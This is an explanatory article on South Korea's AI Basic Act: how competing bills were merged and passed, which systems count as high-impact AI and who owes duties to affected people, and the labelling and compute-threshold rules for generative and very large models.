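# South Korea's AI Basic Act: how it was passed and what it requires

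## How competing bills became one law

The AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act puts duties on businesses that provide AI and commits the state to building up the AI industry. Its purpose in Article 1 is to protect human rights and dignity "while strengthening national competitiveness", in the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

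To learn its duties, a company has to read the Act, its Enforcement Decree and the government's guidelines. The Act leaves many thresholds, methods and exemptions open, and the Enforcement Decree, a binding presidential decree, fills them in. The guidelines explain how the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which drafted the law and enforces it, interprets both texts. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, points out in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the guidelines steer companies but do not bind courts. Article 32, for example, puts safety duties on AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The Decree states the amount, and a ministry notice and a guideline explain what a company must then do.

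The current text has six chapters, which cover general provisions, national institutions, promotion of technology and industry, ethics and trustworthiness, supplementary provisions, and penalties (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Nearly all the duties on business are in Articles 31 to 36, in the fourth chapter. These articles cover transparency, safety, foreign companies' representatives and "high-impact AI". High-impact AI is AI in listed fields, such as hiring or medical devices, that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

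The promotional part is much larger. The science minister draws up a master plan for AI every three years. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, called the National AI Committee in the original Act, steers policy. The president chairs it, and private members hold the majority. The Council had been running since September 2024, and the Act gave it a legal basis. An AI Safety Institute works to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. Further articles cover research funding, technical standards, training data, data centres, regional AI clusters, specialist staff, and special support for small firms and start-ups. These articles mostly just name policies for the government to pursue, as the law firm Shin & Kim noted in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing on the Act's passage. Kim and Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the Washington think tank ITIF,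 still regard the promotional articles as a possible model for other countries, but argue that the regulatory articles could undo much of their benefit.

### The first attempt, 2019 to 2024

The plan for a general AI law dates from December 2019, when the government published its National AI Strategy. According to Park, the strategy set three legal tasks for 2020: a road map for deregulation on the principle "allow first, regulate later", a basic law containing principles and measures against harmful effects, and a task force to reform the law sector by sector. The strategy therefore already contained the two ideas that later conflicted, deregulation and protection against harm.

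The independent lawmaker Kim Kyung-jin had already introduced an industry promotion bill in November 2019, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended the next year. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had asked lawmakers to write human rights principles into the bill. The journalist Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the commission was concerned about biased systems, surveillance, deepfakes and decisions whose basis nobody can determine. The science ministry's own history of the legislation omits this bill and starts with the next one, from July 2020.

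In the new Assembly, the ministry did much of the work behind the scenes. It assigned the drafting to its National Information Society Agency and convened four successive task forces of practising lawyers, scholars and other experts between 2020 and 2023. Lawmakers then introduced eleven bills. South Korean ministries can submit bills themselves, but Park observes that they often go through lawmakers to avoid a public pre-announcement and a regulatory impact assessment. On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee approved a consolidated bill.

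That bill ran into trouble over one clause. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a survey of pending AI bills, describes the clause as it appeared in a bill of December 2022. It let companies research AI and launch AI services first, and the state would regulate only where a problem arose. The same bill required businesses in high-risk fields to give advance notice and take measures to ensure trustworthiness, so AI would still have been subject to rules. The clause was a declaration of principle, and its practical effect would probably have come later, when officials settling doubtful cases or writing new rules could cite a statutory presumption in favour of permission.

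In March 2023, civic groups attacked the bill as written solely to promote the industry. In August the Commission recommended that lawmakers delete the clause and add a human rights impact assessment. The groups made their fullest argument in a 2024 paper, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* ("civil society opinion on the AI bills"). It was written by the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They argued that companies would resist a ban imposed after they had built a product. They also asked how anyone would discover harm hidden by an opaque system, and how investigators would find the cause of an accident if no law had required the company to keep records. These questions raise a serious objection to "regulate later", which works only if problems come to light and someone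 can still trace them.

The consolidated bill never became law. In May 2024 Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, warned that the opportunity would be lost if the bill did not pass that month, and it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Park attributes the failure to the civic groups and the Commission. Kyoungsic Min, a lawyer Andrews interviewed for *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, gave a broader cause, which was worry about generative AI and deepfakes that had grown while the bill was pending. The sources also disagree on when the clause was removed. The four groups wrote that it was removed before the term ended, whereas Park dates the removal to the next Assembly's review. They could both be partly right, because two of the new Assembly's bills brought the clause back.

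### Nineteen bills in the next Assembly

The Act merged nineteen AI bills introduced by lawmakers in the Assembly elected in 2024. By Shin & Kim's count, five came from President Yoon Suk Yeol's ruling party, twelve from the opposition, and two from both sides jointly. Many had the same basic structure and nearly identical lists of high-risk fields. Four civic groups compared the eleven bills pending in October 2024, and the differences they found only loosely followed party lines.

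| Proposal | Bills among the eleven | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on some kinds of AI | Kwon Chil-seung (opposition) | Dropped |
| Users' rights to an explanation, to object and to refuse | Hwang Hee (opposition) | Dropped; businesses must have a plan for explaining results |
| "Allow first, regulate later" | Kim Sung-won (ruling), Kim Woo-young (opposition) | Dropped |
| National AI council | Five bills under the president, five under the prime minister | Under the president |
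| AI Safety Institute | Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sig (both ruling) | Kept |
| Impact assessment as a duty to make an effort | Lee Hoon-ki (opposition) | Kept |

Kwon's ban was weaker than it looks in a table, because the bill left the list of forbidden systems entirely to a decree while writing broad exceptions into the statute. The four groups wanted the reverse. Hwang's bill gave rights to "users", a term that might not cover someone whose welfare claim is assessed by an AI system. Kim Woo-young's bill contained the clause the groups most disliked, but they welcomed the fact that it alone clearly separated the company providing an AI system from the organisation running it for its own work. The merged bill instead used the vaguer distinction in the Ahn, Kwon and Hwang bills, between businesses that develop AI and businesses that use it to provide products or services.

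The Act is stricter on penalties than those eleven bills, none of which punished a business for neglecting its high-risk duties. It lets the ministry issue orders and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. Andrews reported that the Act left out proposals to make companies store or disclose training data, after the culture ministry had raised concerns about them.

The merger also changed the Act's central term. Most of the bills referred to AI in "high-risk" fields, while the final text uses "high-impact AI". Park traces the phrase to Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when Canada's parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the South Korean vote.

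The science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, unanimously according to the law firm Yulchon's notice *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A week later President Yoon declared martial law, and the Assembly then impeached him. The bill still cleared the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December. The committee's chairman conceded that parts might be unfinished, but wanted the law to go ahead "with the passenger doors open" (Park's translation) and be fixed by a later amendment. The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December, with 260 of 264 lawmakers in favour according to Andrews. Acting president Choi Sang-mok's government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676.

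The Assembly passed the bill almost unanimously in the middle of a constitutional crisis, which suggests that it had become uncontroversial among members. It still had critics outside the Assembly, including Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights. Interviewed by Kim Seong-i (2026) in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, Jang complained that the ministry and industry had rushed the law through without enough discussion with civil society.

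### Why the ministry put speed first

Park agrees that the law was rushed, and argues that the ministry put getting a law enacted quickly ahead of making it complete and coherent, partly because it feared blame. South Korean media and voters tend to turn on the government when a serious accident happens and there is no law to punish anyone, a habit one scholar of public administration calls "bashing culture".

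The rest of Park's explanation is that several ministries were competing for authority over AI. Today's science ministry was formed by merging a science agency with a telecoms regulator, and AI policy went to the division descended from the regulator. That regulator had begun as a postal agency and later took on telecoms, internet services and digital platforms. A single law covering every sector would give the science ministry the largest share of authority over AI.

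Park argues that the ministry put promotion and regulation into one bill because, to move fast, it needed votes from people who wanted opposite things. In this kind of deal, which political scientists call logrolling, each side accepts the part it dislikes to get the part it wants. Industry would get support programmes, while civic groups and progressive lawmakers would get the legal duties they wanted. According to Park, ministry officials have informally implied as much, describing the legal basis for promotion as the real aim and regulation as politically unavoidable. The committee was poorly placed to tidy up the combined bill. Fights over public broadcasting take up most of its attention, so eleven of its twenty members were former journalists and three had a scientific or technical background.

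Park, who sits on a division of the Presidential Council, took part in these events. The professor advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU's approach and chaired the academic subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the Council's later demands for amendment. The claim about haste still has good support, since two successive science ministers publicly pressed the Assembly to hurry, one in May 2024 and the other that December. The claim about territory is harder to establish. It rests on the ministry's institutional history and Park's reading of its motives, and the civic groups were themselves asking for an EU-style law across all sectors, so the ministry could have arrived at one without seeking power. However, all eleven bills the groups examined assumed that the science ministry would be in charge, rather than the independent regulator the groups wanted, which fits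 Park's reading.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) gave its reasons in a press release on the day of the vote. It argued that leading countries were writing AI rules that favoured themselves, citing the American executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act of June 2024, and that South Korea needed a basic law to strengthen its competitiveness and make AI trustworthy. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, added that the Act would end uncertainty for companies, bring in large public and private investment, and help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers. Much of this is compatible with Park's story, since a government that believes it is in a race has an honest reason to hurry. The argument about uncertainty is the weakest, because the Act left its thresholds and exemptions to a later decree and so removed little uncertainty on the day it passed. The civic groups also doubted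 the need for new powers to promote AI, because a framework act on informatisation already let the government support new technologies.

### From the vote to July 2026

The ministry assigned about 80 experts to work on the Decree and guidelines in January 2025, before the Act was promulgated. Doubts about the Act soon spread. On 17 April Hwang Jung-a, one of the few scientists on the committee and a sponsor of one of the nineteen original bills, introduced a bill with thirteen colleagues to delay enforcement by three years. The ministry denied in July that it had decided on any postponement. On 1 September the Human Rights Commission asked the Speaker to treat the proposal with caution, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). Although the Commission had criticised the legislation for years as too soft, it was now defending the duties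 the legislation contained. Hwang's bill did not get enough support in committee.

The Presidential Council, which owes its statutory basis to the Act, was among the doubters. Item 34 of its AI Action Plan, which came out in draft in December 2025 and in final form on 25 February 2026, faults the regulatory provisions for lacking clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' rules. The Council had considered a delay. It settled for what it called a "second-best approach", which was to let the Act start on time and repair it afterwards. As Park summarises the item, it directs the ministry to prepare four changes to the statute:

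- protect the "affected person", such as a job applicant, where the Act now protects the "user";
- divide duties more clearly among those who develop, distribute and deploy AI;
- clarify how far a developer answers for what others later do with its system;
- improve the transparency provisions.

On 30 December 2025 the Assembly passed its first amendment to the Act, which merged nine bills. The measures that Asia Economy lists in *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* are almost all promotional, including a reorganised Council, new AI research institutes, public data for training, help for start-ups, and access to AI for disabled, elderly and poor people. None of the four changes in Item 34 is among them. The Assembly may have passed the promotional measures first because they had support from every side, whereas each of the Council's proposals would move a burden from one group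 of businesses to another.

The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026 and issued the Enforcement Decree on 21 January. The Act took effect on 22 January, with a grace period of at least a year for fines. Developers therefore had one day between the release of the final Decree and the start of the duties it specified. Item 34 had criticized this shortage of time.

The parts of the amendment that needed further rules took effect only on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now give AI products priority consideration when buying goods or services, and the law provides grounds for exempting them from liability if such a purchase causes damage. The state may also pay part or all of the cost of AI services for people who struggle to afford or use them. The draft rules of May 2026, which Shin & Kim summarise in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), define this group broadly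 to include disabled people, people over 65, job seekers, women returning to work after a career break, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. Other provisions that took effect in July let ministries direct money from a state venture fund to AI start-ups, and let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with the science minister's permission.

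## Which AI counts as high-impact and who must do what

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact only if it is used in a field listed in Article 2(4) and is likely to have a significant effect on people's lives, safety or rights, or to put them at risk. For example, student assessment is a listed field, and a program that marks school exams might well affect pupils' rights, but one that only lays out the exam papers is unlikely to.

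CSET's translation gives the ten fields in full, and Park sorts them by whether the AI mainly endangers people's safety or their rights.

| Mainly safety | Mainly rights |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions |
| Production of drinking water | Decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a service or what people pay for it |
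| Medical devices, including digital ones | The system for providing and using health care |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, in criminal investigations and arrests |
| Transport vehicles, facilities and systems | Student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school |

The Act has one set of duties for all ten fields, but Park argues that the two groups need different safeguards. A rejected job applicant needs to know the criteria behind the decision, while people who live near a nuclear plant gain more from safety standards, test procedures and incident logs. A person should also make the final decision about someone's rights, whereas in a safety system it may be enough for someone to watch and step in during an emergency.

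The government can add fields by presidential decree, without new legislation from the Assembly. It can also designate systems that serve only national defence or security, which Article 4(2) exempts from the whole Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Act does not ban any use of AI outright, so high-impact is its strictest category.

### From self-review to impact assessment

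Under Article 33, a business must first review for itself whether its AI is high-impact before offering an AI product or service. If it is unsure, it may ask the science minister to confirm, and the minister can set up an expert committee for advice. The ministry stresses in its guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), that asking is optional. A company that decides its system is high-impact can carry out its duties without asking for confirmation. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact does not have to tell anyone, so the ministry may learn of the mistake only after something goes wrong.

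Once a system counts as high-impact, Article 34 requires five measures:

- a risk management plan;
- a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as is technically feasible;
- a plan for protecting users;
- human management and oversight;
- documents showing what the business has done.

The Presidential Council can add measures. A separate article requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact AI. Under the Enforcement Decree, a business must post the main points of its plans at its premises or on its website, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI, though it may leave out trade secrets. It must also keep its records for five years.

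The ministry has tried to make these duties manageable for small firms. Existing staff can take on the oversight role alongside their other work, and nobody has to watch the system around the clock. A company should explain results in detail when they seriously affect users' rights, but a general description of the system is enough when the effect is minor.

The Act puts all these duties on the "AI business operator". Article 2(7) divides these operators into development operators, which develop and provide AI, and utilization operators, which provide products or services using a development operator's AI. Shin & Kim name OpenAI and Naver, the South Korean search company, as examples of development operators, and Wrtn Technologies, whose writing service runs on AI models, as a possible utilization operator. One company can be both. Article 34 does not divide its duties between the two types.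 *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise finds little in the Act on who in the supply chain owes which duty. The ministry's guideline does divide the duties, and Park sets out the division item by item.

| Duty | Development operator | Utilization operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Makes the system explainable and describes the training data | Writes the explanation plan and carries it out |
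| User protection | Manages data, tests, monitors and collects feedback; also answers for the system's design | Manages data, tests, monitors and collects feedback |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Yes | Yes |

The overlap is smaller in practice than in the table. If a utilization operator gets a system from a company that has already taken the first three measures, and does not significantly change the system's function, the Decree treats the operator as having taken them. The operator may also ask the developer for the material it needs, although the developer only has to try to cooperate.

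A company that does make a significant change can become a development operator. The ministry's example is a business that builds a high-impact system on top of a general-purpose model. This partly answers Park's complaint that neither the Act nor the guidelines reassign duties when a system's purpose changes. But according to Park, the ministry has not made clear whether the maker of the general-purpose model is then free of the high-impact duties. The Presidential Council has asked the ministry to explicitly exclude general-purpose models.

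Article 35 imposes a much weaker duty. An operator "shall endeavor" to assess in advance how its high-impact product will affect people's fundamental rights, with attention to groups especially vulnerable to AI. An operator that does not do so faces no order or fine. The incentive is commercial, since public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed.

The ministry assigns impact assessments to utilization operators, including resellers that have no contact with the people the AI will be used to evaluate. Park objects that they will have to base the assessment on how they imagine customers might use the product. A separate law on AI in public administration sets a firmer rule for public bodies that run AI, requiring them to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027.

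### How the ministry narrowed the class

Read literally, Article 2(4) could cover a lot of ordinary software in hospitals, banks and schools. The ministry narrowed it in two ways. First, a schedule to the Decree exempts certain digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

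Second, the ministry's guideline on what counts as high-impact focuses on systems that act without human involvement. According to Park's summary, it covers hiring, electricity and water supply, and certain decisions about public services only when they are fully automated. It covers health care services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, and medical devices only in the highest risk class. An AI system that ranks job applicants but leaves the choice to a manager is therefore probably not high-impact.

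On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the ministry said that little other than self-driving cars of Level 4 and above qualified as high-impact AI yet. Level 4 cars drive themselves without human help under set conditions. The ministry's point was that the rules were aimed at future risks. Self-driving cars are also on the Decree's list of exemptions, so the Act may impose few extra duties for the clearest example of high-impact AI.

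The remark was already hard to reconcile with the guideline. The guideline also covers some loan reviews that AI significantly affects, as well as exams and student records in schools, and Park's summary of it mentions no condition that the AI must act alone. The ministry then adopted a revised version of the guideline on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

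By November the remark gave companies little guidance. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in Seoul that companies still could not tell where the high-impact class ended. According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), a report on the seminar for ZDNet Korea, Kang said it was unclear whether the class covers insurance pricing, automated investment or personnel decisions other than hiring. Classification can also be unclear when a person makes the final decision. If an employee approves a loan after reading an AI score, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result, and Kang wanted clearer criteria for doing so. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

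More AI systems can also become high-impact without any change in the law. For example, a hiring tool that only advises a manager may become high-impact once the employer lets it reject applicants by itself.

### Who owes what to a job applicant

Park uses a hiring example to show whom the duties protect. Company A develops a hiring tool, B resells it unchanged, C uses it to recruit, and D applies to C for a job. C lets the tool decide alone, so the tool is high-impact under the ministry's guideline.

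| | A, developer | B, reseller | C, employer | D, applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider: high-risk duties | Distributor: lighter duties | Deployer: high-risk duties | Affected person: protected |
| The Act, as the ministry reads it | Development and utilization operator: high-impact duties | Utilization operator: high-impact duties | User: protected | Affected person: not protected |

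Once the EU law's postponed rules for high-risk AI apply, both A and C will have to protect D. B will mainly have to check that the tool carries the EU's conformity mark, avoid passing on tools that break the rules, and cooperate with the authorities.

Under the South Korean Act, A and B owe their duties to C, because Article 2(8) defines a user as whoever receives an AI product or service. D received only a decision and is therefore an "affected person", which Article 2(9) defines as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. The plans that Article 34 requires are for protecting users. On the same reading, they protect hospitals, nuclear plant operators and railway companies, but not patients, neighbours and passengers.

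This protection is oddly placed. C chose the tool, can negotiate a contract with its supplier and controls how the tool works day to day. Park points out that the guideline even asks for efforts to compensate users after an incident, which contract law already handles. But A, which may never see the tool in use, has to monitor it in real time, check it regularly and arrange training. The EU leaves oversight during use to the deployer and requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee. The South Korean approach works especially badly for developers who release a model for anyone to download, because they do not know who their users are.

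When an AI affects someone other than its user, as with D, the ministry recommends that operators design their user protection with affected people in mind, and it suggests asking for their opinions every three or six months. Park sees no basis for this in the statute. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, Article 3(2) gives affected people a right to request an explanation of an AI's result, as far as is technically and reasonably feasible. However, Article 3 is not on the firm's list of provisions that the ministry can enforce with orders or fines, so D would have little recourse if C refused.

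### Whether the text leaves the applicant out

The ministry reached this result by deciding that a company like C is not a utilization operator. Its guideline excludes businesses that use AI only internally and businesses that sell only what an AI has produced. For example, a company that makes videos with OpenAI's Sora counts as a user, according to Shin & Kim.

The ministry was reasonably worried about the burden on industry as a whole. Employers in every sector, including hospitals and banks, now use AI that they did not build and may not understand. If all of them were operators, each could need a risk plan, a named overseer and five years of records for each high-impact system, even though often only the developer can explain how the system works.

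Park argues that the Act supports a different reading, and the guidelines would not stop a court from adopting it. A utilization operator provides products or services "by use of" a developer's AI, and Park thinks those words describe a company like C better than a developer or reseller. Park adds that the Assembly modelled the Act on the EU's law, under which companies like C have duties. The Future of Privacy Forum took the text the same way before the ministry's guidelines came out, describing the two kinds of operator as effectively developers and deployers. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which the law firm Cooley published just after the Act took effect, warns that the Korean and EU categories do not match.

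The word "provide" is a problem for Park's reading, because a utilization operator must provide an AI product or service, and C does not provide D with one. An operator must also do business related to the AI industry, which the Act defines as industries that develop, make or distribute products or services using AI, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). That definition fits a reseller like B quite well but an ordinary employer poorly. Article 35 has separate rules for operators that provide high-impact products and for public bodies that use them. The legislative history also gives Park little support, because the Assembly did not adopt the clearer division of roles in Kim Woo-young's bill.

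Park has a better argument, based on the Act's purpose. The list includes hiring, lending, public services and student assessment because of what employers, banks, agencies and schools might do to people with AI, so it is strange to regulate only the suppliers of the tools.

The ministry's own guidance is also inconsistent. In the operator-duty guideline, responding to a company that has bought a system and only runs it, the ministry says that utilization operators also need a risk plan, though the company may adopt the developer's. That would make C an operator after all, unless the ministry had in mind a company that runs the system as a service for customers.

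On the wording alone, the ministry seems to have the stronger case about C, so an amendment would be a safer way to protect D than waiting for a court to agree with Park. The Presidential Council has already asked the ministry to prepare one. CCIA (2025), a Washington-based trade group for technology companies, objected to the definitions for a different reason. It asked the ministry to limit "user" to the final recipient of a product, which would exclude companies that build AI into their own services, and to separate developers' duties from deployers'.

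### A bank that may be no operator at all

In the hiring example, at least the supplier has duties. Kang's main example at the November seminar was a financial company that develops its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. The company could argue that it is not a development operator, because it does not provide the AI it developed, and not a utilization operator, because it provides loans, not an AI service. It might then have no duty even to tell applicants that an AI had assessed them, and people who do not know this are unlikely to challenge the result.

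Kang said only that the wording leaves room to argue that the law exempts such a company, and that lawmakers should close the gap. If that argument held, a bank could escape the Act by building its own system, a perverse result given that a supplier selling it the same system would have risk management and testing duties. Nobody might then owe any duties for some of the loan reviews that the ministry included in its guideline on high-impact AI.

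The same problem would limit a bill that Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers introduced in the summer of 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026), an article on the news site iNews24, reports that the bill would expand the high-impact fields to include AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation and personnel management. The sponsors are concerned about excessive control of workers and job security. The bill would settle Kang's question about personnel decisions after hiring. But if the ministry kept its present definitions, an employer that bought the software would still be the protected user, and an employer that wrote its own might have no duties. Workers would gain more if the bill also changed who counts as an operator.

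### Too little protection or too much paperwork

Civic groups object mainly to the lack of protection for people like D. In September 2025, during the ministry's consultation on its draft rules, they called for the protection of citizens affected by AI. In December, the Human Rights Commission asked for changes to the draft Decree to protect human dignity. The day after the Act took effect, the civic groups accused it of ignoring people's safety and human rights. The hiring and loan examples support these criticisms, because the Act defines the affected person but gives operators almost no enforceable duty towards that person.

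ITIF makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Articles 33 to 35 demand too much. It regards the self-reviews, plans and documents as box-ticking, and thinks the definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover statistical models in a spreadsheet. It wants each sector's ministry to set measurable targets for AI, and the national standards institute to design tests of whether systems meet them.

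ITIF was writing before the final Decree, which made compliance easier by letting one company rely on another's measures. The ministry's focus on full automation has since excluded many ordinary tools from the high-impact class. ITIF's basic criticism still applies, since a company can complete every document and still sell a tool that unfairly rejects good applicants. Rules based on measured results might even serve D better than the present duties, because a test of a hiring tool would have to examine what happens to applicants. However, ITIF's plan would need reliable tests for each field, and fairness in hiring is much harder to measure than the purity of drinking water.

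## Labelling of generative AI and safety duties for the largest models

The science ministry estimates that few companies provide high-impact AI. Far more provide generative AI, which produces text, sound, images, video or similar output, and these companies must comply with Article 31 on transparency. Article 32, on safety, applies only to a handful of very large models. According to Park, none of these models was South Korean in the spring of 2026.

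### Three duties that partly overlap

In Park's translation, Article 31 requires an AI business operator to do three things:

- notify users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI;
- indicate that output comes from generative AI;
- tell users clearly when sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from real ones come from an AI system.

Output of the last kind is commonly called a deepfake. If a deepfake is all or part of an artistic or creative work, the notice may take a form that does not spoil enjoyment of the work.

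The company that provides the product to users has all these duties, even if another company built the model. According to Andrew Eichen's IAPP guide to the Act, the duties do not apply where the use of AI is already obvious.

Advance notice is the easiest duty to meet. Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree lets a company give it on packaging, in a manual, in the terms of use, on screen or on a sign in a shop. Park is unsure whether such a general disclosure satisfies the Act's requirement to notify users beforehand. The notice may also go to someone who does not need it, such as a company that buys a hiring tool and already knows that it is AI. The Act does not require anyone to notify the job applicant.

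The duty to label generative AI output and the duty to disclose deepfakes overlap, because both apply to a realistic video made with generative AI. Park calls this overlap a drafting error. The duties do differ in scope, since the labelling duty also covers text and cartoons, and only the deepfake duty has an exception for art. But nearly all deepfakes come from generative AI, so the Assembly could have written a single labelling duty with a stricter rule for realistic output.

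The ministry has more or less created that rule through the Decree and its transparency guideline of January 2026. Ordinary output can have either a label that people can see or hear or a machine-readable mark that software detects. A deepfake must have a label that people can see or hear. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* links the stricter treatment to the risk that deepfakes will cause social confusion.

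A company that chooses a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that the output is AI-generated. The chair of the Assembly's science committee directed the ministry to put this requirement in the Decree. Park sees no good reason for the requirement, because people who have just used an AI tool already know that AI produced the output.

### One image in three situations

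When a user views an AI-generated image in the app that made it, the company does not have to mark the image itself. A logo or notice on the screen is enough, according to Shin & Kim's detailed description of the guideline's methods.

Once the user downloads the picture, other people may see it without seeing the app, so the company has to label the file. It can put a visible logo in the image, or it can use an invisible watermark or metadata (information stored in the file) if it tells the user at the time of download that the picture is AI-made.

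Next, the user asks for a photorealistic picture of a real politician accepting a bribe. A notice on the screen is still enough while the picture stays in the app. If the user downloads it, an invisible mark is no longer enough, and the company must add a label that people can perceive. The company must also consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users, so an app for children may need a simpler notice.

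The deepfake duty in Article 31 applies to output that is hard to distinguish from reality, even if it doesn't depict a real person, so a photorealistic image of a lighthouse might count.

The methods for downloaded files vary with the type of output.

| Output | Visible or audible label | Machine-readable mark | If it is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | Note at the top of the document | Metadata | Not applicable |
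| Image | Logo in the image | Watermark or metadata | Visible label |
| Video | Logo, or a notice at the start | Watermark or metadata | Logo throughout the video |
| Audio | Notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata | Notice at the start |

If a deepfake video is a work of art, the company may show the notice at a different time from the main content. The guideline also has rules for services whose output people mostly experience on the spot. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of a conversation or display a logo throughout. A game can identify a character as AI in the character's name or first line of dialogue.

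### People who make and post fakes

The Act places no duty on the person who posts the picture of the politician, since that person is only a user. Park regards this as a basic failing because ordinary users are responsible for most deepfakes.

Professional producers can be users too. Shin & Kim give the example of software that makes actors look younger. Its developer and the company that sells it as a service to film-makers both have transparency duties, but the film producer and the streaming platform generally do not. The audience might therefore never see a label, even if the supplier labelled everything it delivered to the producer.

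Visible labels are also easy to remove. Anyone can crop a logo out of an image or trim a notice from the start of a recording, and Shin & Kim find no legal basis for penalising people who remove a mark if they are not AI business operators. Someone who wants to deceive others has an obvious reason to remove the label, so labels are more likely to help when people share a fake carelessly.

The stricter rule for deepfakes can leave them harder for software to detect than harmless images. A company may add an invisible watermark to the picture of the politician, but the visible label alone satisfies the rule. If someone crops out the label, software may have nothing left to detect, while the watercolour might still have its watermark. Requiring both kinds of mark would be safer. Even then, Park points out, machine-readable marks work well only if platforms and other distributors agree on technical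 specifications and build tools to detect them.

### What companies asked and what lawmakers proposed

Companies have had trouble working out what Article 31 requires. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Jo Byeo-ri, Electronic Times, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk for the Act had received 461 online queries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 (46 percent) were about transparency, including how to carry out the duties, and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact. The labelling rules apply to many more companies, so the larger number of queries does not necessarily mean they are harder to understand.

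One complaint was that invisible watermarks have little practical use, because a company that adds one must still give a separate notice. A legal expert told Jo that the Act itself causes confusion because it makes AI business operators responsible for labels without distinguishing visible from invisible ones. The expert thought it would be more efficient to give the duty to model developers, because they have the technical means to add invisible watermarks. A small firm that builds an app on another company's model may lack those means.

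Lawmakers introduced two bills on labelling in July 2026, both described in Ahn Se-jun's article. On 8 July Kim Woo-young and sixteen colleagues proposed exempting output where AI had only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had similarly asked the government in October 2025 to exclude minor modifications. The case for exempting colour correction is strong, because a label on every retouched photograph would tell people little. Generated backgrounds are riskier because they can make it look as if someone attended a protest or visited a crime scene, so the exemption would need to exclude edits that change what a picture appears to show.

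Later that month Ahn Cheol-soo proposed dividing the labelling duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and companies that build services on their models, which would add labels that users can recognise. This would match each company's duty to what it can do, much as the EU's law does. A deepfake could also keep its watermark after someone cropped out the visible label. The division would work less well for models that anyone can download and modify, since a developer cannot ensure that others keep its watermarking in place. In late September the Assembly's committee was still reviewing a bill to split the duty.

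Neither bill would extend the duty to people who post deepfakes. The bills would probably not satisfy ITIF, which objects to mandatory labelling as a blunt instrument.

### The three tests for the largest models

Besides setting the amount of training computation for Article 32, the Decree adds two further tests. The article covers a system only if it meets all three:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers);
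- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have broad and significant effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The 10²⁶ figure is the total number of operations over all of training, as Cooley makes clear. Eichen's guide mistakenly gives it as operations per second, a speed far beyond any existing computer.

For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the total:

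training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

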